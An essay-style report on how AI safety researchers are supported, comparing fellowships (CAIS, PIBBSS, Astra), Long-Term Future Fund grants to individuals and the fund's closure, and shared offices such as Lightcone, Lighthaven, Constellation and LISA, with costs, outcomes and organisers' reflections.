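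The organisers judged the fellowship clearly worth running but not clearly an outstanding success. They thought six weeks was a little short for a research project, though they expected most of the value to come from contacts, skills and changes of plan. Fellows said they benefited about equally from each week, which hints that a seventh would have been worthwhile. More than half reported some difficulty with their mental health during a pandemic summer, and two of them partly blamed open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success. Fellows therefore still had some of the trouble that the research scholars had described, even with a mentor and a short deadline.

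In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, hired philosophers, from doctoral students to professors, instead of beginners. It thought philosophers were good at abstract problems with no clear answers, and wanted them to find and clarify confused ideas in the AI safety literature. *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, an early draft by Elliott Thornley, denied that coherence theorems exist. People often cite these theorems to argue that advanced AI will behave like a single-minded maximiser. J. Dmitri Gallow re-examined instrumental convergence, one of the two main ideas behind *Superintelligence*. Philosophers like these could have been useful outside readers for MIRI.

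The fellows also worked quickly. Halfway through, they posted their drafts for criticism in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. By the end of the year, according to CAIS's *AISN #28* (2023), a dozen philosophers had written 21 papers in seven months and started two books and three conference workshops. They had also arranged a special issue of a leading journal, which received more than 30 papers. This last number is the most encouraging because it means philosophers outside the fellowship had begun to write about AI safety too.

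Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists the grant that funded the fellowship at $1,433,000. The grant also paid for a workshop and competition prizes, so the fellowship cost at most about $119,000 per philosopher. The earliest papers turned three in 2026, so someone could now check which of them AI safety researchers use. A count of papers wouldn't show this, because academic philosophers already know how to write papers and their careers reward them for it.

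Seven months was enough for these fellows partly because they had learned a method elsewhere. A newcomer without one would have to spend much of that time finding out what good work looks like, which the mathematician at FHI struggled to do.

### PIBBSS and the need for feedback

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run summer fellowships since 2022 for researchers from fields that study natural intelligence. Nora Ammann co-founded it and led it until June 2024. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she admits that after two years she wasn't entirely happy with its concrete research output. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because the researchers had no feedback on whether they were making progress. She argues that theory alone gives researchers little guidance on where to go next.

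PIBBSS responded by adding structure. In 2023 it asked fellows for reports at the start, middle and end of the programme, setting out their goal, their plan, why the work would matter and how it might fail. *Retrospective*, the organisers' review of that year, credits the reports with more and better output. Ammann also wanted 10% to 15% of each group to experiment with current AI models, partly for the effect on the other fellows.

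Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon would hardly have described their work as depending on "immediate feedback loops with present day" systems. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, answered that he'd be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day, and that he was arguing only against long periods of philosophy before any contact with evidence. Their views may be similar. Darwin had a great deal of evidence, but he also had decades to think about it, and fellows with only three months have to get their evidence sooner.

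By 2024 PIBBSS was taking more senior people, and the organisers found their work closer to publication. Six of eight mentors rated the results at 7 out of 10 or better, and one fellow, Agustín Martínez Suñé, was offered a postdoctoral position. Most of the projects were technical, though, such as measuring patterns inside neural networks. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by a donor who worked at MATS, raises the concern that PIBBSS was moving away from the speculative research that no one else would support. A shift towards work that produces results by September would be understandable.

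### Astra and the few independent places

Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, opened the strategy and governance stream of its Astra Fellowship in September 2026. It chose this subject because the organisations it hosts kept saying that job candidates, even those from established safety programmes, lacked strategic judgement and initiative. The *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* offers $8,400 a month until February 2027 and separate weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. Most fellows work on their mentor's priorities. Constellation expected only "a small number" to pursue their own strategy questions, and said the bar for this was high.

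This reverses the approach of FHI, which gave the most freedom to people who were just starting and didn't know what to work on. Constellation meant its independent places for people who have worked full-time in AI safety for several years and already have a neglected problem in mind. It pairs less experienced people with a mentor. Constellation's approach seems more sensible given what the research scholars said about lacking structure, but it gives most of the freedom to people who have already found their question.

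The strategy stream cannot have produced results yet. More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, about the share that Clay estimated for alumni of nine fellowships together. *AI 2027*, which came out of that cohort, is better evidence about strategy. It began as a scenario that Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on with Daniel Kokotajlo during the fellowship. They had to finish it afterwards, and fellows from their stream co-founded the AI Futures Project, which published it. The forecast is too recent to count as a lasting contribution, and Kokotajlo might well have written something like it without Astra. Still, it shows that a short fellowship can start serious strategic work when the fellows join someone who has been thinking about the question for years.

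### What the shorter form gains and loses

A donor can fund more people through short programmes. On the rough figures above, two years of a research scholar cost about $198,000 and five months of an Astra stipend cost $42,000, so a donor could fund nearly five Astra fellows for the price of one scholar. This understates Astra's full cost, because the stipend excludes the office, the staff and the mentors' time. Still, spending less on each person suits a funder who can't tell in advance who will do well.

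Mentors also supply part of what the scholars missed. They can say whether a paper is good, and they usually know someone who might use the result. But their time is limited. The 18 volunteer mentors in the 2020 summer fellowship together spent roughly 170 hours on it, and giving the same weekly attention for two years would take far more.

A short fellowship makes it hard to change research direction. Someone who spends four months discovering that their original question is the wrong one has no time left to learn a new subject. Prunkl's move from physics to AI ethics would have been hard to fit into Astra, and harder still into a summer fellowship.

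The donor from MATS makes a similar argument about people who connect theory with experiment and sometimes open up new lines of research. The donor estimates that training them ideally takes 12 to 24 months, while MATS runs for ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also picks people to suit its mentors' preferences rather than for original ideas. The estimate comes from experience and nobody has tested it, but it is a notable concession from someone who helps run one of the field's largest short programmes.

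The same donor points out that AI safety employers have little demand for such people, though the few who succeed often build organisations of their own. A programme that reports how many of its fellows found jobs will therefore tend to undervalue them. It may also stop choosing them, since a fellow who spends five months on an odd question and leaves without a job offer worsens its figures.

A fellowship could offer both guidance and independence by hiring people for five months with a mentor, then letting a few stay for another year to work on a question of their own. By then they would have some idea of what good work looks like. Astra already offers help to fellows who want to start an organisation when they finish, but someone who only wants another year to think would probably have to apply for a grant and work alone.

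## Grants to researchers working alone

From 2017 to 2026, people who wanted to work on AI safety without an employer usually thought first of the Long-Term Future Fund. A small group of managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, made grants from its pooled donations. In nine years they made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Some of the money went to organisations, but a large part paid individuals to study or do research on their own.

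### From application to renewal

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who lived on such grants, said in 2021 that each application took him about a day. Working out a research strategy beforehand and publishing parts of it took much longer. He advised newcomers to start by asking, in the spirit of Hamming, what the most important problems in the field are and how they will solve them. An applicant who took this advice did some unpaid strategic research before getting a grant, even if the grant was for object-level work.

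One manager then assessed the plan and budget. The fund's chair and the director of its parent organisation, EA Funds, reviewed the grant amount. Applicants in 2022 and early 2023 waited a median of 29 days for an answer, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. One manager guessed that colleagues made an explicit estimate of costs and benefits for only 5% to 20% of grants.

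Grants were small. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million over sixteen months, or about $37,000 each. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 worth $5.36 million over the next eleven months, or about $38,000 each. When money was short, the managers kept grants about the same size but funded a smaller share of applicants, 19% in the second period compared with 37% in the first.

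Six months was the most common length, and few stipends ran beyond a year. Pay for six months of full-time work ranged from $6,000 for somebody in Buenos Aires to about $70,000. Managers often aimed for 70% of what the person would earn in a similar industry job, which they hoped would attract good people without attracting grifters. But grantees had to buy their own health insurance and find their own desk. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. For somebody who could earn $200,000 in industry, the rule therefore gives:

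stipend = 0.7 × $200,000 = $140,000

equivalent salary = $140,000 ÷ 1.4 to $140,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ $100,000 to $117,000

The real pay cut was closer to 50% than to 30%. The reduced pay could still be good by academic standards, and one reader asked why the fund didn't match university salaries instead. Another replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which a fund can't offer.

Grantees sent private reviews of their work to the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds' *December 2021* explains that public reports were optional, and 52 of the 327 grantees in the later period asked for none. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as chair, Asya Bergal (2023) admitted that most people in the community knew fairly little about how the fund operated.

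Grantees did not have to produce results to keep the money. One grantee in Oxford, who had asked for about £40,000 for six months and received it all at once, said the only bad consequence of producing nothing would be that future funders would say no.

The fund therefore only really reviewed a researcher's work when deciding whether to renew a grant. Alexander Turner, who studied why AI systems might seek power, received about $30,000 from the fund in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the fund gave a team he led $115,411 and approved a further $220,000 for a year of his own research. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with most of Turner's chosen directions, but recommended the money because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had thought those directions could yield.

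Other researchers ran out of money through no fault of their own. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the field, collapsed in November 2022. By the end of that year the fund had raised its standard, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen short. In mid-2023 it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of applications that met the new standard. One person who applied in April had heard nothing four months later, despite emailing twice, and for someone living on a six-month stipend a wait that long has much the same effect as a rejection.

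### Grants for learning skills

Many of the grants paid for study. The fund called these upskilling grants, and the amounts in its 2023 report range from $745 for taking part in a course to $110,000 for a year of training. Unlike grants for open research, they have a curriculum and a fairly clear test, which is whether the person gets a job or a place on a research programme.

Jay Bailey, a software engineer with almost no experience of machine learning, received one of these grants in 2022. He gave the fund figures for 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor, and it gave him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing. He had planned to do 25 hours of serious work a week but managed about 20. Within five months he had won a place at MATS, a mentoring programme. His tutors helped him learn faster, and people at organisations where he hoped to work told him which parts of his reading list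 to drop.

Funding a student to learn existing material is a sensible use of money, but it isn't protected time for reflection, because the student has already decided what to learn and why. Open research is harder on the person doing it, because a researcher who has been stuck for three weeks can't assume the ideas they are working on are right, as a student with a textbook can.

Success at study should also be easier to check. In 2023 a reader asked what share of these students were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund was evaluating them, partly with outside help, and hoped to share something in a few months. No evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

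### What became of the grantees

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is the only public evaluation that follows individual grants. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so each grantee had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, a former research scholar at FHI, suggested the project.

Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two forums where much of the field publishes, then judged the outcome against what he thought one could have expected. He made a few further enquiries but mostly didn't consult anyone, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much he could learn from public information. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

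| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, slightly lower than his table shows. He could find little about six of the grants, and the rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. These six were also larger than average, at $48,000 each.

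At first he took silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these cases, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better.

Sempere published two examples of the method. In the first, Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 in the two years after the grant. Sempere could count the views, but couldn't tell whether the videos produced any researchers or changed anyone's plans. In the second, a $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open until it could cover its own costs. The centre's organiser supplied most of the evidence for that evaluation.

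Neither of these people was a lone researcher, and the public table doesn't separate researchers from everyone else. It measures success against expectations, so a modest project that went to plan scores higher than an ambitious one that fell short. It also can't show what the grantees would have done without the money. Sempere kept his notes on the other grants private because a bad public review based on a quick search could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, nobody else can check the same 23 grants to see which ideas people still use.

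Later checks are less thorough. A contributor to an online discussion spent up to 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants, and found at least 14 doing work relevant to AI safety or related causes. Someone else pointed out that the fund's grantees were the most accomplished applicants and so the least likely to end up with nothing. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the fund in 2023 and planned to do so again, according to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. But it evaluates funds to guide donations and doesn't try to trace each grantee's ideas.

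### Three attempts at working alone

People usually cite Wentworth as the success story. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things for about a year, and got his first grant in late 2019. In 2021 he expected to make about $90,000, chose his own research agenda and called the work an awesome job. In September 2022 the fund gave him $180,000 for another year to apply his work on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will tend to settle on the same high-level concepts.

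Other people took up his ideas quickly. He had proposed a programme called selection theorems, on what sort of agent tends to emerge from processes such as evolution or training. In the same month as his own grant, the fund paid two people $26,342 to work on one of the programme's subproblems. He also mentored newcomers at MATS. The grant didn't provide colleagues or a supervisor, but he had a wide technical education, enough savings or other income to last a year without a grant, and LessWrong readers who argued with what he wrote.

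The second case is a researcher who took a two-month grant from the fund in 2023 to find out whether independent work would suit them. They planned to find an open problem in each of several areas of alignment research and spend a week or two on each problem. Experiments took less time than expected, but deciding what to do next and writing up the results took much longer. By the end, the researcher had some first results, was enthusiastic and clearly wanted to continue.

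This person didn't have enough money to keep working without funding. They applied to a programme that took applications from individuals and relied on about five evaluators, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, but it turned them down. While waiting for other funders, they signed up to deliver food and hoped to win some prize money in a machine-learning contest. The two months were a very worthwhile test of personal fit, but far too short to show whether they could do something original.

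The third, a programmer who writes as rmoehn, stopped working on AI alignment in March 2020 after four years. He spent the first year as a research student and then worked part-time until the end of 2018. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months at about $5,000 a month. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) lists what he produced: an analysis of whether one can safely interrupt a learning system, several pieces of software based on Christiano's ideas, 23 outlines of possible research projects, and some experiments. He also ran a calendar of AI safety events and a remote writing group.

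It wasn't enough to persuade Christiano to keep funding rmoehn, or the Long-Term Future Fund to start. rmoehn blamed nobody else. He had only a bachelor's degree and had to learn the basics of machine learning three times. He lived in Kagoshima, in the far south of Japan, and didn't want to move for family reasons, so he rarely met anyone who could vouch for him.

Nine months later he added that he should have done his projects in one area, so that each built on the last, instead of starting from scratch every time. In May 2021 he wrote that this would also have let him keep building relationships with the researchers in that area. By then he had helped run admissions for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and he said he planned to work in software.

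rmoehn drifted, by the definition used here, even though he worked hard and produced a good deal. He had a topic that other people cared about and a well-known researcher paying him, but neither gave him regular contact with someone who could tell him in month three that he was about to start from scratch again.

### How one person gets stuck

A lone researcher has to decide each day what to work on, when to drop it, and whether the day's work was enough, whereas an employee usually knows what the organisation wants by the end of the quarter. New ideas compete with the current project, and no colleague is waiting for that project to be finished. The researcher on the two-month trial found all these decisions hard, and also felt guilty about taking holidays on donated money.

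Progress is also hard to see. rmoehn liked software because he knew when it worked, whereas research always left him doubting that it was useful. Another researcher, who worked alone in London for some months after nine months of study, said that ideas develop slowly without experienced people to comment on them, so it is difficult to know whether to persist or try something else.

Publishing online often brings independent researchers little feedback. A 50-year-old independent researcher warned newcomers that LessWrong seems open to a wide range of people and ideas but can be more like a club for people who share certain problems and methods. A good idea outside those interests may get no reply. Wentworth found that experienced researchers ignore most posts, partly because explaining what is wrong with them takes so long, but will often comment if the writer asks them directly.

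Working around other people doesn't always keep a grantee from drifting. The grantee in Oxford had a desk two days a week in a building full of people working on similar causes, and had explained the planned work aloud dozens of times. The writing still stalled for months because the grantee didn't really believe it would help anyone. They organised a retreat instead, which at least produced something measurable.

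Short grants make slow questions riskier. Suppose a question needs three years, and that a funder renews good work 80% of the time. With six-month grants the researcher needs five renewals, and with one-year grants only two:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

0.8^2 = 64%

The 80% figure is invented, and real renewals aren't independent, since somebody who has won three is likely to win a fourth. But the difference is large enough to affect what a sensible person chooses to study. If a decision takes a month, a researcher on a six-month grant needs something to show by about the end of month five. Wentworth's applications took only a day each, so the paperwork was a smaller burden than having to look promising twice a year.

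A doctorate offers some protection if the research goes badly. An employee of FAR AI, a research organisation, pointed out that somebody who does a mediocre doctorate still gets the title, while somebody who spends the same years on independent research that fails has very little to put on a CV.

### Peers, coaches and mentors

The researcher on the two-month trial worked at home for the first month and in a local office for the second, and said that having a desk there made a lot of difference. Colleagues made them take breaks and were available to comment on half-finished work. The researcher planned to find a collaborator next time, because it is easier to keep a promise made to someone else. rmoehn's writing group served a similar purpose, but he only started it in the last few months of his attempt.

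The fund also gave $80,000 in 2022 for health coaching for people in AI safety, and $10,000 in 2023 to someone who helped alignment researchers improve their work through one-to-one conversations. Other grants paid for researchers to work with mentors. One gave an early-career researcher $45,000 to spend nine months working with Owain Evans and others.

MATS tried a fuller version with people who had finished its main programme and wanted to continue their projects. It gave them a place in a shared office, weekly short talks and a visit to Google DeepMind. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* draws on an exit survey of 16 people and a later survey, with interviews, of 18. Because the samples were small and MATS had already selected these people twice, we can't tell from the surveys how much of anyone's progress came from working around others.

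The evidence for all these remedies is mostly testimony, but it is consistent, and a weekly conversation with a frank colleague costs almost nothing compared with a $50,000 stipend. A funder could reasonably require applicants to name two people who have agreed to read the work and say what is wrong with it.

### Supervision and outsiders

The FAR AI employee didn't know of any other field in which junior people work alone with no clear structure or supervision, and doubted that many of them would become good senior researchers that way. Some of the people who approved the grants shared this view. Thomas Larsen recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study how a small AI model makes decisions, but also encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done at one. He thought the grant was a good use of money if none of them hired Bloom.

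Wentworth argues for independent work on the grounds that nobody yet knows the right way to think about alignment. An organisation tends to hire people to pursue its senior staff's agenda, and if all the existing agendas start from the wrong ideas, more supervision produces more work of the wrong sort. People with unusual backgrounds may see something others have missed, and his own work drew on economics, systems biology and statistical mechanics. Another participant, replying to the FAR AI employee, added that the money could be well spent even if most independent researchers produced nothing useful, provided a few found new approaches.

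The backgrounds of successful outsiders strengthen both arguments. Steven Byrnes, one such outsider, took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while working an ordinary job. By his own account, his first original ideas were bad, and he blogged about better ones for roughly a year before applying for funding. His salary meant he could be wrong during that year without losing his income. The Long-Term Future Fund turned him down but told him what was missing, and somebody passed his application to another funder, who supported him. In 2022 the fund gave a different researcher $16,600 to build on Byrnes's theory of how the brain produces social instincts.

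Some of the fund's other well-supported individuals weren't working entirely alone either. Turner's 2022 grant topped up a fellowship at a research centre in Berkeley. Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical work MIRI published, received $100,000 from the fund as half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. Two years is unusually long for this fund, and Kosoy was working on questions that take longer than most to make progress on.

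On this evidence, a grant for open research works best for somebody who has already shown good judgement in public, and most beginners would do better with a mentor. Sempere's observation about past experience supports this. He also saw the drawback that people have to do the work for free before anyone will pay them for it. This favours people with spare time over those with long working hours and children, and Byrnes found it exhausting alongside a full-time job and children of his own.

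Few of these grants went to strategic research. Most of the fund's 2022 and 2023 money for individuals paid for technical projects, study or help with degrees. One person received $7,645, about a fifth of the average grant, to spend a year examining the assumptions behind most work on alignment and AI forecasting. This is close to the most purely strategic question that this kind of grant could support.

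### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and stresses that his colleagues may see things differently. He writes that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several had large programmes, and people were discussing how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

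Parikh thinks the field needs to get better at noticing and acting on important things that others have overlooked, and he doubts that its main shortage is people to read applications. He considers full-time grantmaking poor preparation for this because it leaves little time for technical work or for building anything, and because past commitments make it hard to change one's mind. Cotra made much the same complaint about her years of grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them.

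His last reason is the most relevant to people who work alone. Some of the grants he was keenest on created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he lists grants to individuals among the awkward types. These awkward grants took up so much time that he began to change which grants he would consider. He accepts that the centre's trade-off was reasonable, but he didn't want to keep making it.

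EA Funds immediately opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, under Lowe Lundin. Parikh didn't want to hand over the old name because he thought the old fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people and the new team should build its own record. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can likewise declined to carry over its evaluation of the old fund and said it would assess the new one in early 2027.

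Lundin's team believes the field lacks organisations. It argues that individuals have many courses, fellowships and study grants, but that anyone who wants to start an organisation gets much less help, and that new donors will soon have more money than existing groups can use. A first cheque of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. The FAR AI employee had reached a similar conclusion because more organisations would mean more supervised jobs for people who would otherwise work alone.

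Individuals can still apply for grants, as can new and existing organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transformative AI Fund* page (2026) lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and includes AI governance and forecasting in the fund's scope, so strategic research should qualify. The new fund also takes applications at any time and doesn't require an introduction, which Parikh particularly wanted to preserve. But it started with only about $900,000 from the old fund, enough for about 24 grants of the old fund's average size.

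The remaining $2.8 million or so was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a platform that Habryka had just started. *Lightcone Commons* describes a process in which evaluators rank the projects they like, donors choose which evaluators to trust, and donors who want to support the same project share the cost. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with another round every three months. Individuals are eligible, and the platform imported most of the old fund's live applications.

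This clearly helps a lone researcher, because a single application can reach several donors who disagree with each other, and an odd proposal needs only one of them to like it. The drawback is that a three-month wait between rounds is long for somebody with four months of funding left, although donors can also give trusted people a budget to make small grants in the meantime. Manifund, another platform, works mainly in that way. Its page *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, from 22 people who choose how to spend other donors' money.

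Someone who wants a year to think and doesn't want to found anything could apply to all three. At the Transformative AI Fund, they would compete with would-be founders, whom its staff consider scarcer. On the two platforms, their chances would depend heavily on whether an evaluator or regrantor already knew their work.

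## Shared offices and residences

Grant recipients who work alone can take a desk in a shared office for company. Since 2021, donors have funded several such offices, mainly in Berkeley and London, for people who work on AI safety.

Most of the help people get in a shared office is small and unplanned. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened its office in September 2023, gave the examples of finding someone who can sort out a software package or who will spend ten minutes criticising a new idea about how a model works. Neighbours in an ordinary rented office can rarely do either. It is also easier to get comments on a draft from someone sitting nearby. Other people's working hours give the day some structure, which the researcher on the two-month trial had missed at home.

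A shared office doesn't provide a salary, free time or a research question. The grantee in Oxford worked among friendly colleagues two days a week and still got stuck for months. LISA's founders seem to have recognized this limit, since they thought support should go mostly to people who already had a mentor, collaborators or an exceptional record.

### What the Lightcone Offices cost

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed them in March 2023. Lightcone started in a WeWork because it didn't know whether anyone wanted an office, and had the space running in three weeks. Roughly 100 people eventually had more or less permanent access, and three organisations, including FAR AI, had their main office there. Lightcone estimates that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all, including guests and people who came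 to parties.

Rent cost about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000. Lightcone's own staff also spent time on the offices worth about $75,000 a year. Some readers added this up to $185,000 a month, because they treated the yearly staff cost as a monthly one:

mistaken total = $70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000 + $75,000 = $185,000

correct total = $70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000 + ($75,000 ÷ 12) = $116,250

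That is $1.4 million a year, not $2.2 million. Over 18 months it comes to $2.1 million, but Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, put the total closer to $3 million. A second floor, kept for five or six months, added nearly $400,000 in rent. Extra food, furniture and the last few weeks presumably account for the rest of the difference.

With 100 regular members, the correct monthly total comes to about $1,160 each, or $14,000 a year. Habryka's higher figure gives about $18,000 a year. Lightcone thought it was paying about one and a half times the rent it needed to, partly because it wanted the option to leave at short notice. At a normal rent, each member would have cost about $11,000 a year, close to the $10,000 that LISA later budgeted for a basic office in London.

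For a researcher on a stipend of $140,000, a $14,000 desk is worth buying if it makes the year's work at least 10% more valuable. One reader thought the money would do far more elsewhere. He assumed that the offices had 30 full-time users who would be a third less productive without them, so Lightcone was buying ten extra months of work each month. He claimed that the same money could support 50 people in Europe, but he had used the mistaken total. At his rate of $3,700 per person per month, the correct total would support about 31.

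An organiser replied that people will always take free money and make some effort to please the giver, but that it is much harder to get them to do specific, difficult things. This is a reasonable answer to the plan for Europe, though it could also apply to free desks.

### Why the organisers closed the offices

The organisers said cost had little to do with the decision. Habryka had assumed that the people working on AI safety and effective altruism were roughly on track to solve the problems they cared about, so helping all of them would do good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and doubted it much more afterwards. He suspected that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback had made AI products more profitable and so attracted investment. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding the leading AI companies.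 By January 2023 he couldn't justify spending so much effort helping a community that might be doing harm.

Ben Pace, who ran the offices with him, thought that people there didn't do much to help each other grow, and that few new projects came out of the offices except between people who had already known each other for a long time. He named some exceptions: Alex Mennen's maths talks, John Wentworth's Framing Practica sessions, and some of the work on shard theory, which tries to explain how values form in a mind as it learns. Pace also found it hard to experiment with an office, because once the hosts have promised people a desk, they mostly have to leave them alone.

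If Pace is right about new projects, chance meetings produced much less than advocates of shared offices hope. But he relied on his impressions, and a researcher can talk a colleague out of a bad idea without starting a project with them. Before the closure, he interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other people for about 45 minutes each. He heard of several good effects he hadn't known about, but the interviews would have been more useful a year earlier.

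Competition for status was another reason. Habryka worried that the offices had strengthened an inner circle, and even he felt anxious about being left out of it. He had given in to strong pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". Pace said they invited people whose work they respected, but also people in good standing with the wider community, such as those with a major funder or widely read research. In the last year, good standing had decided many of his choices. An organiser later said that Lightcone would probably have invited Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, if the offices had existed five years earlier and he had asked.

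Several researchers had also told Habryka that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from its social life. He said he didn't really know whether the evidence supported this. People who left and then got less done had less reason to tell him, and some of those who did well may have just had fewer meetings. Comparing what the same people wrote before and after they moved would be a start, but nobody seems to have tried it.

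One reader objected that most of Habryka's complaints were about the field, and that Habryka hadn't explained how an office made those problems worse. The reader also thought that anyone who lists only harms is likely to reach the wrong answer. This is a good reply to Habryka's broader worries, but it doesn't address the organisers' points about collaboration and admission. Another reader thought Lightcone's work had done a great deal of good, because he expected AI to be much easier to make safe than Habryka did, but he still agreed with closing the offices.

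### Lighthaven

Lightcone's next space was Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley that it had bought with a $16.5 million loan and turned into a campus of seven buildings. Between 10 and 20 people work there permanently, including Lightcone's staff. Most other users come for conferences and short programmes that outside organisations run.

Lighthaven also charges for most things. The team says this makes people less sycophantic, which makes sense because a paying customer has less need to stay on good terms with the host. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower rates for projects the team thinks are good for the world. At that price, a month of 21 working days would cost $2,100 to $5,250, so Lighthaven can't replace the old offices for somebody who needs a desk all year.

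In 2025 the Lighthaven campus earned $3.2 million and spent $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest. That December, Lightcone Infrastructure warned that it would probably shut down and start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million for all its work. By mid-2026 its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above that threshold. A researcher with a secure grant may still lose a permanent desk at Lighthaven if the campus closes.

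The best outcome data come from Inkhaven, a residency in November 2025. Forty-one writers paid to come to Lighthaven and publish a blog post every day for a month. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts scored an average of 50 in readers' votes, compared with 28 for everyone else's. Eleven of their posts, or about 5%, reached the month's top 20, compared with fewer than 2% of the others.

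Inkhaven's participants were already keen writers, and forum votes measure what members enjoy that week. Inkhaven is also odd evidence for protected time, since it set a deadline every day. It does suggest that a shared routine can help people finish things, which the researchers working alone had found very hard.

### Constellation and LISA

Constellation (the Berkeley centre that runs the Astra programme) and LISA both kept the model that Lightcone gave up, a large office where people work side by side for months.

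| | Lighthaven | Constellation | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways in | Book an event or join a programme | Fellowships, incubator, hosting and visits | Apply as a person or an organisation |
| Price to users | About $100–$250 a day, with discounts | Visiting fellows receive funding | Varies by means; some short visits free |
| Size | 10–20 permanent residents, thousands of event guests a year | Over 250 people a week in 2026 | Planned for 120 researchers |
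| Results reported | Inkhaven's posts and votes | Careers of Astra fellows | Papers, hires and testimonials |

In a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, Constellation says it prefers an office to a series of events because people who see each other for months have time to develop trust and continue a conversation. Pace had concluded almost the opposite, that a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, with perhaps a small office attached, would do more good. Both may be right about different people, since a newcomer can meet 40 researchers at a workshop, while somebody revising a long argument needs a reader who remembers the last version.

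Constellation occupies five floors in downtown Berkeley, according to its *Site Operations Lead* listing. Its visiting fellowship pays people who already work full-time on AI safety to spend three to six months there, with little set structure. *Visiting Fellow*, a 2025 listing, also mentions round-the-clock access, talks by senior researchers and chances to get feedback. With this fellowship, Constellation probably comes closer than the other offices to offering all four protections, though only for a few months. In *Constellation Research Center*, on Idealist, Constellation describes its network as among the most productive in the field. That may be true, but choosing people who were already productive could be enough to explain it.

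LISA's directors and an advisory board made up of the heads of member organisations decide who may join. They look for good research or a convincing reference, as well as humility, curiosity and "cultural fit". Long-term residents pay different rates depending on their circumstances, and LISA encourages people who can't pay to get in touch. In its early appeal for funds, LISA estimated that a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or $2.28 million with subsidised space for individuals and new organisations. Adding ten research fellows at about $100,000 each would have brought the total to $3.74 million. Open Philanthropy has since recommended a grant of £563,600, nearly three-fifths of a year's basic budget.

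That appeal lists five papers by people who worked mainly from the office. One of them showed that sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, worked well enough to be worth developing. Researchers still use them, so the paper has a good claim to lasting value as object-level research. But all five came out in September or early October 2023, within weeks of LISA's opening. Their authors must have done most of the research before then, so although LISA can take credit for housing them, it deserves little for the papers.

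The testimonials are better evidence of what the office itself contributes, although LISA chose which to publish. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Joseph Miller of FAR AI describes asking Arthur Conmy, whose paper he was trying to build on, questions directly and having useful conversations about autoencoders with Hoagy Cunningham. People ask more questions when they can walk over to someone's desk, though Miller might have got the same answers by email.

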